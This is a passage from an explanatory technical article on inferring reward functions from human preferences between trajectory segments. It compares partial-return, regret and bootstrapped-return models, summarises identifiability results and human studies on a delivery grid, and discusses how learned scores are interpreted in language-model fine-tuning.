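A better repair is to fix the reward in the absorbing state at zero and include segments in which the task ends early. Suppose one two-step segment goes from Near to the goal and then stays in the absorbing state, while another goes from Far through Near to the goal. With −1 per move, their scores are −1 and −1.9, so the labeler prefers the first with probability 0.71. With +1 per move, the scores are 1 and 1.9, and the probability falls to 0.29. The constant no longer cancels, because it applies to one move in the first segment and two in the second.

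The failure therefore depends on which segments the labeler sees. Knox gives the condition in a footnote to the slides *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*: the two segments have equal length and include no steps from the absorbing state. The general proof for regret used segments that run past the end of the task. Partial return also avoids the problem with those segments if the reward after the end is known to be zero. Regret still has an advantage with single-step segments, where it needs no steps from the absorbing state.

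The repair assumes that people count the time after a task as worth nothing, an assumption that didn't come from the preferences. Knox and colleagues doubt that people always will, for instance if finishing frees the agent for other paid work. If a labeler counts each free step as worth 2, the learner will treat a move worth 1 as if it were worth −1. The extra labels may also be computer-generated. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 pairs with such labels to each of their datasets to compensate for partial return's ambiguities.

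### Single steps and an unknown discount factor

Suppose an agent can receive a reward of 1 now and end the task, or receive 0 now and 2 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 1.8 and is the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.4, waiting is worth only 0.8, so the agent should take the immediate reward.

If segments contain only one step, their partial returns are 1, 0 and 2 in both cases. The discount factor doesn't affect them, because it multiplies only rewards after the first. Under logistic noise, the labeler prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0 with probability 0.73 each, whatever the discount factor, so no number of labels is enough to determine whether to wait.

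With regret, the labels differ. Taking the reward of 1 has a regret of 0.8 when the discount factor is 0.9, and waiting has a regret of 0.2 when the discount factor is 0.4, so the labeler prefers the better action each time. As shown earlier, the learner can find the optimal policies from such labels without knowing the discount factor.

Two-step segments would solve the problem for partial return in this example. Waiting and then receiving 2 would score 1.8 or 0.8, compared with 1 for taking the money immediately. But single-step segments are common in practice, notably in fine-tuning language models.

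The other solution is to give the learner the labeler's discount factor, which is difficult because nobody can observe it. Knox and colleagues add that people generally don't discount by a constant factor per step, so there may be no right number. Assmus and colleagues note that most existing methods leave out discounting when they score segments. If the learner also planned without discounting, it would always wait in this problem, which is wrong for a labeler with a discount factor of 0.4.

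### When partial return is enough

Skalse and colleagues reached more favorable results for partial return under different assumptions. In their setting, the learner knows the discount factor, which is strictly between 0 and 1, and the reward after a task ends is zero. The labeler can also compare segments of different lengths, including a segment with no steps.

If the noise is logistic with a known scale, these comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. The proof compares a single step with the empty segment, which has a score of zero. The earlier formula for differences in regret then gives the step's reward. For example, if the step is preferred 27% of the time, its reward is ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1. A step in the absorbing state also has a score of zero, so it can replace the empty segment, which would be odd to show a person.

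Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from the start states are also enough. They do not determine the rewards of unreachable transitions. They also cannot rule out potential shaping that gives all start states the same potential, because such shaping changes every trajectory's return by the same amount.

Skalse and colleagues stress that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. Without noise, the comparisons may determine the reward much less precisely, depending on the task. Ties can sometimes reveal the size of a reward. If the discount factor is 0.9 and a labeler is indifferent between one step of action B and two steps of action A, worth r and then 0.9r, then B is worth exactly 1.9 times as much as A. In other tasks, any change that keeps the rewards in the same order and leaves zeros at zero produces the same labels. Replacing 11 with 9 in the gamble is such a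 change, so the gamble remains a counterexample even under these assumptions.

Partial-return preferences are enough in the two-route example, because the labeler can now compare the whole longer route with the direct exit. In general, a noiseless ranking of whole trajectories is enough when a task involves no chance, since the agent can follow the best trajectory from where it starts. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when segments have a minimum or maximum length, as they do in most experiments.

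For tasks with chance, they show that noiseless preferences are enough to identify the reward if people compare lotteries over trajectories instead of single trajectories. These preferences determine the reward up to a positive scale factor and the same two harmless ambiguities that remain with noisy comparisons of whole trajectories. In the gamble, the labeler would compare an even chance of winning or losing with the safe outcome, and choose the gamble when r_win is 11 and the safe outcome when it is 9.

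## What the proofs mean for learning rewards from people

The theorems assume a labeler who follows one preference model exactly and compares every possible pair of segments, but real people compare a few dozen pairs and don't follow a formula.

### Choices in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both models on human choices in a study released in 2022. Participants recruited online watched a van move around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination paid $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and either event ended the task. Each step cost $1 on white road and $2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers taught participants these amounts and let them drive the van. Each participant then gave preferences for 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments.

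The study excluded 58 of its 143 participants for scoring too low on a comprehension test, and another 35 for at some point preferring hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences. They understood the rewards well, but the grid's design made the best route hard to find from most cells.

The table shows how well each model predicted choices held back for testing. Every model used the true rewards with a fitted scale. The last model also fitted the weights of the three parts of a segment's score.

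| Model | Test loss | Weight of start value | Weight of partial return | Weight of end value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | – | – | – |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | 0.573 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted weights | 0.548 | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

Regret predicts people's choices better than partial return, but neither model is exact. Partial return achieves half of the fitted model's improvement over guessing, and regret achieves about five sixths. The gap might be smaller on randomly chosen pairs, because Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree.

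The fitted model gives the start value only about half the weight it has in the regret model. Suppose two segments have the same partial return, but the van in the second starts 10 points of value ahead, wastes 2 points and ends 8 points ahead. The first van makes no mistakes, so its segment has lower regret. With the fitted weights, people would still choose the second 68% of the time, because they give it some credit for its good starting position. The proof requires the top-ranked segments to be the optimal ones, which is no longer true with these weights. Showing people segments that start in the same state would largely avoid the problem, because the start value then cancels and the other two weights are almost what regret requires.

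Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from the choices and tested the resulting behavior on a scale where random moves score 0 and optimal behavior scores 1. They first used 1,437 preferences, each between two segments with the same number of moves before the task ended. The regret learner scored 0.999 and the partial-return learner scored −12.7. A constant added to every reward cancels in such pairs, so the partial-return learner could not infer from these preferences that each move costs money.

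The researchers then collected more preferences, including pairs whose segments end at different times. With the full data, both learners scored above 0.9, which Knox and colleagues define as near optimal. Removing only the early-ending segments brought back the scores of −12.7 and 0.999. In this task, then, the unknown constant caused most of the poor performance, and comparing segments that end at different times corrected it.

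With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret learner was near optimal more often than the partial-return learner, but with about 180 or more, both always were. Knox and colleagues found a similar pattern on 100 random grids, where each learner received computer-generated labels that followed its own model. With 30 preferences, the regret learner was near optimal on 83 grids and the partial-return learner on 73. With 3,000 preferences, they were near optimal on 96 and 91 grids.

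### The cost of learning by regret

Learning rewards with the regret model requires optimal values for every candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues used successor features to avoid solving the task again for each candidate. Successor features work when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as moves made and goals reached.

For any fixed policy, a program can compute in advance how much of each feature the policy will collect from each state. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that walks from Far to the goal collects 1.9 discounted moves and 0.9 discounted goals. A policy that never reaches the goal collects 10 discounted moves and no goals. If a candidate reward function gives −1 per move and 10 for the goal, the first policy is worth −1.9 + 9 = 7.1 and the second is worth −10. If the candidate gives +1 per move and nothing for the goal, the policies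 are worth 1.9 and 10.

The learner estimates V∗ by taking a smooth maximum of these values, which makes the search easier, and does the same for Q∗. For the delivery grid, Knox and colleagues prepared policies by solving the task under about 70 randomly generated reward functions. They left out any policy that was optimal under the true rewards, so that the learner could not simply pick an optimal policy from the set.

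The estimate's accuracy depends on the stored policies. If none of them does well under a candidate reward function, the learner underestimates how well a policy could do under that function. Choosing suitable policies and features is harder in complex tasks, and Knox and colleagues report that even on their grid, regret learning was slower and its loss was unstable.

Hejna and colleagues introduced Contrastive Preference Learning in 2023. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain, this method also assumes regret preferences but learns a policy from them directly, so it doesn't need to model optimal values for each new candidate reward function.

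### Regret preferences mistaken for rewards

Most systems assume partial return, even though regret fitted people's choices better in the delivery study. Knox and colleagues examined the consequences in their 2024 AAAI paper on optimal advantage. The two models differ only in what they sum across steps, which is the reward for partial return and the optimal advantage, A∗, for regret. So if people choose by regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return will learn an approximation of A∗ and use it as a reward.

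With a discount factor below 1, treating A∗ as the reward does no harm if the learner recovers A∗ exactly. The highest reward available in every state is 0, so the agent can earn a total of 0 by always choosing a zero-reward action, and it can't earn more. Every state therefore has an optimal value of 0, which makes the optimal value of each action equal to its immediate reward, A∗. The same actions remain optimal.

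Estimation errors can change this. In the undiscounted corridor, moving forward has an advantage of 0, and moving back has an advantage of −1 in Far and −2 in Near. Suppose every learned estimate of these advantages is 1.5 too high. Moving forward still has the highest estimate in each cell, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate reaches the goal. But the estimate for moving back in Far is now 0.5. An agent that adds up the estimates as rewards can push against the wall there forever and collect an unlimited total, so it has no reason to reach the goal.

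Knox and colleagues made a general prediction based on such loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. If any loop has a positive total under the learned rewards, the agent will never end the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task, even when continuing forever would be right. These biases can help or hurt, depending on what the true rewards favor.

Knox and colleagues checked the prediction in 1,080 learning runs on grids of at most ten cells. In each run, they compared an agent that picked the highest learned number with one that treated the numbers as rewards. The agents' performance differed in 75 runs, and 73 of those differences fitted the prediction. In the other two, both agents were near optimal. The misreading made no difference to performance in the remaining 1,005 runs, but the researchers could not say in advance which errors would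 produce a positive loop. Segments that continue past the end of the task also help, because they pull the highest learned number in each state towards zero.

Treating advantage as reward can speed up training, because the agent doesn't have to discover the later consequences of its actions by trial and error. On 100 grids, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true rewards.

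A computer generated the labels in these experiments using the regret model, so the results may explain why partial return has worked in practice if people choose roughly by regret.

### Scores for language models

Language-model fine-tuning uses single-step segments, in which the state is the conversation so far and the action is the model's whole answer. An algorithm uses raters' comparisons to learn a score for each answer.

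If the score is a reward, as it is usually interpreted, then training the model to maximize the score of its next answer amounts to using a discount factor of 0 between turns. Knox and colleagues object that nobody has justified this choice for systems such as ChatGPT, which hold multi-turn conversations. The labels provide no evidence for it either, because partial return over a single step doesn't depend on the discount factor.

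Knox and colleagues propose interpreting the score as an optimal advantage. Suppose a user asks for help with a contract, and the best reply is to ask which country's law applies. That question contains no legal help, but it improves the rest of the conversation. If raters prefer it for that reason, the question's score already includes that benefit, and choosing the highest-scoring answer is right for any discount factor. The training procedure stays the same but no longer needs an arbitrary discount factor.

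This is an interpretation of existing methods. Knox and colleagues did not test whether raters judge an answer by where it leads the conversation. Raters would have to imagine the later turns to judge this way.

The distinction would matter in practice if developers added up scores over a whole conversation. When raters compare answers to the same prompt, any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out, so the best answer to each prompt need not score zero. Scores that were too high could then reward long conversations, like the positive loop in the corridor, and scores that were too low could reward short ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most fine-tuning still uses single steps, where the preference models hardly differ, and that they knew of no wide use of comparisons over several turns.

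### Changing how people choose

Researchers can also bring people's choices closer to a learner's model by influencing how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this, mostly on the delivery grid, in a study published in 2026. They encouraged some participants to choose by partial return and others by regret, and compared both groups with a control group.

One experiment showed participants each segment's partial return or regret. This requires knowing the true rewards, so it was only a proof of concept. Another taught participants to calculate one of the two scores and had them practice with feedback. A follow-up used the same training but then tested people on a new space-themed game with different rewards. The simplest intervention changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"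 or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the percentage of choices that the noiseless version of each model predicted, first in the control group and then in the group encouraged to follow that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown on screen | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
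| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Different question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Regret predicted more choices than partial return in all four control groups, which supports the 2022 finding. Displaying a score, or training people on the same game they were tested on, could move them towards either model. Training them on one game and testing them on another moved them only towards partial return, as did changing the question. The smaller experiments should be read with caution, because their statistical tests counted every label separately although each group had only 9 or 10 people.

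People seemed to agree with regret but found it hard to calculate. In the new game, those trained on regret rated their agreement with the rule at 6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for partial return. They rated their ability to work out the score at 4.6, compared with 6.0, and found it harder to concentrate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue prevented the training from carrying over, and suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

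When people followed a preference model more closely, the learned rewards were not always better. On the delivery grid, people trained to use partial return did so, yet the partial-return learner performed worse with their labels than with the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's identifiability problems. Only 72 of the 500 pairs in that experiment included a segment that ended early. The result fits the theory that if a preference model doesn't determine the optimal policies, people who follow it faithfully won't supply the missing information.

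The evidence from people is weakest when outcomes depend on chance, which is where regret has its clearest theoretical advantage. In a version of the grid with tunnels that led to random places, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked ten people which path reflected better decision-making. Regret predicted 61.2% of their choices, compared with 65.9% in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Asking the question that way, at least, did not get people to judge the decision to enter a tunnel separately from where the van came out.

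### When people are wrong about the task

Even a person who tries to choose by regret may not know what optimal behavior is. Assmus and colleagues raised this objection in 2026, and Marklund and Van Roy (2024) had already based a rival model on it in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. In their example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows the robot taking a single step to the left edge of a grid, and another shows it taking two steps by a different route.

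A person may wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. This person prefers the first clip. If a regret learner is built on the correct grid, without wrapping, and on the assumption that the person knows how the grid works, it will infer that the left edge itself carries a large reward.

Marklund and Van Roy score a segment by its bootstrapped return, Σσ r + V(sₙ), where V is the person's own, possibly wrong, estimate of future reward from the last state. The learner fits both r and V to the choices, so the supposed shortcut raises V at the left edge and leaves r unchanged. The choices can separate r from V because segments that end in the same state have the same V, so a preference between them depends only on the rewards along the way. The learner can then discard V and plan with r and its own knowledge of the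 grid.

The Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which a reward function learned from a person's preferences between segments ranks complete futures as the person does. Some reward function must describe the person's preferences over complete futures, including uncertain ones. The person must also judge every segment by imagining that the future unfolds according to the same policy and transition probabilities, under which the starting state has no lasting effect. If r and V then reproduce all the person's preferences between segments, r ranks complete futures correctly, even if the person's beliefs about the task are wrong.

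This would remove a serious limit of regret learning, because a learner with the right reward function could find a route the person didn't know existed. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulations, their algorithm recovered the reward function efficiently even from choices based on false beliefs. However, the learner has to estimate a second unknown function from the same choices, and the person's imagined future has to be consistent from one segment to the next.

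The delivery study offers only indirect evidence about whether people choose this way. Bootstrapped return gives the start value no weight, regret gives it full weight, and the participants gave it about half. Knox and colleagues also learned rewards with a version of bootstrapped return that used the true optimal values, and regret did as well or better with every amount of data. This comparison did not test bootstrapped return's main advantage, because the true values replaced whatever the participants believed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left bootstrapped return to future work.
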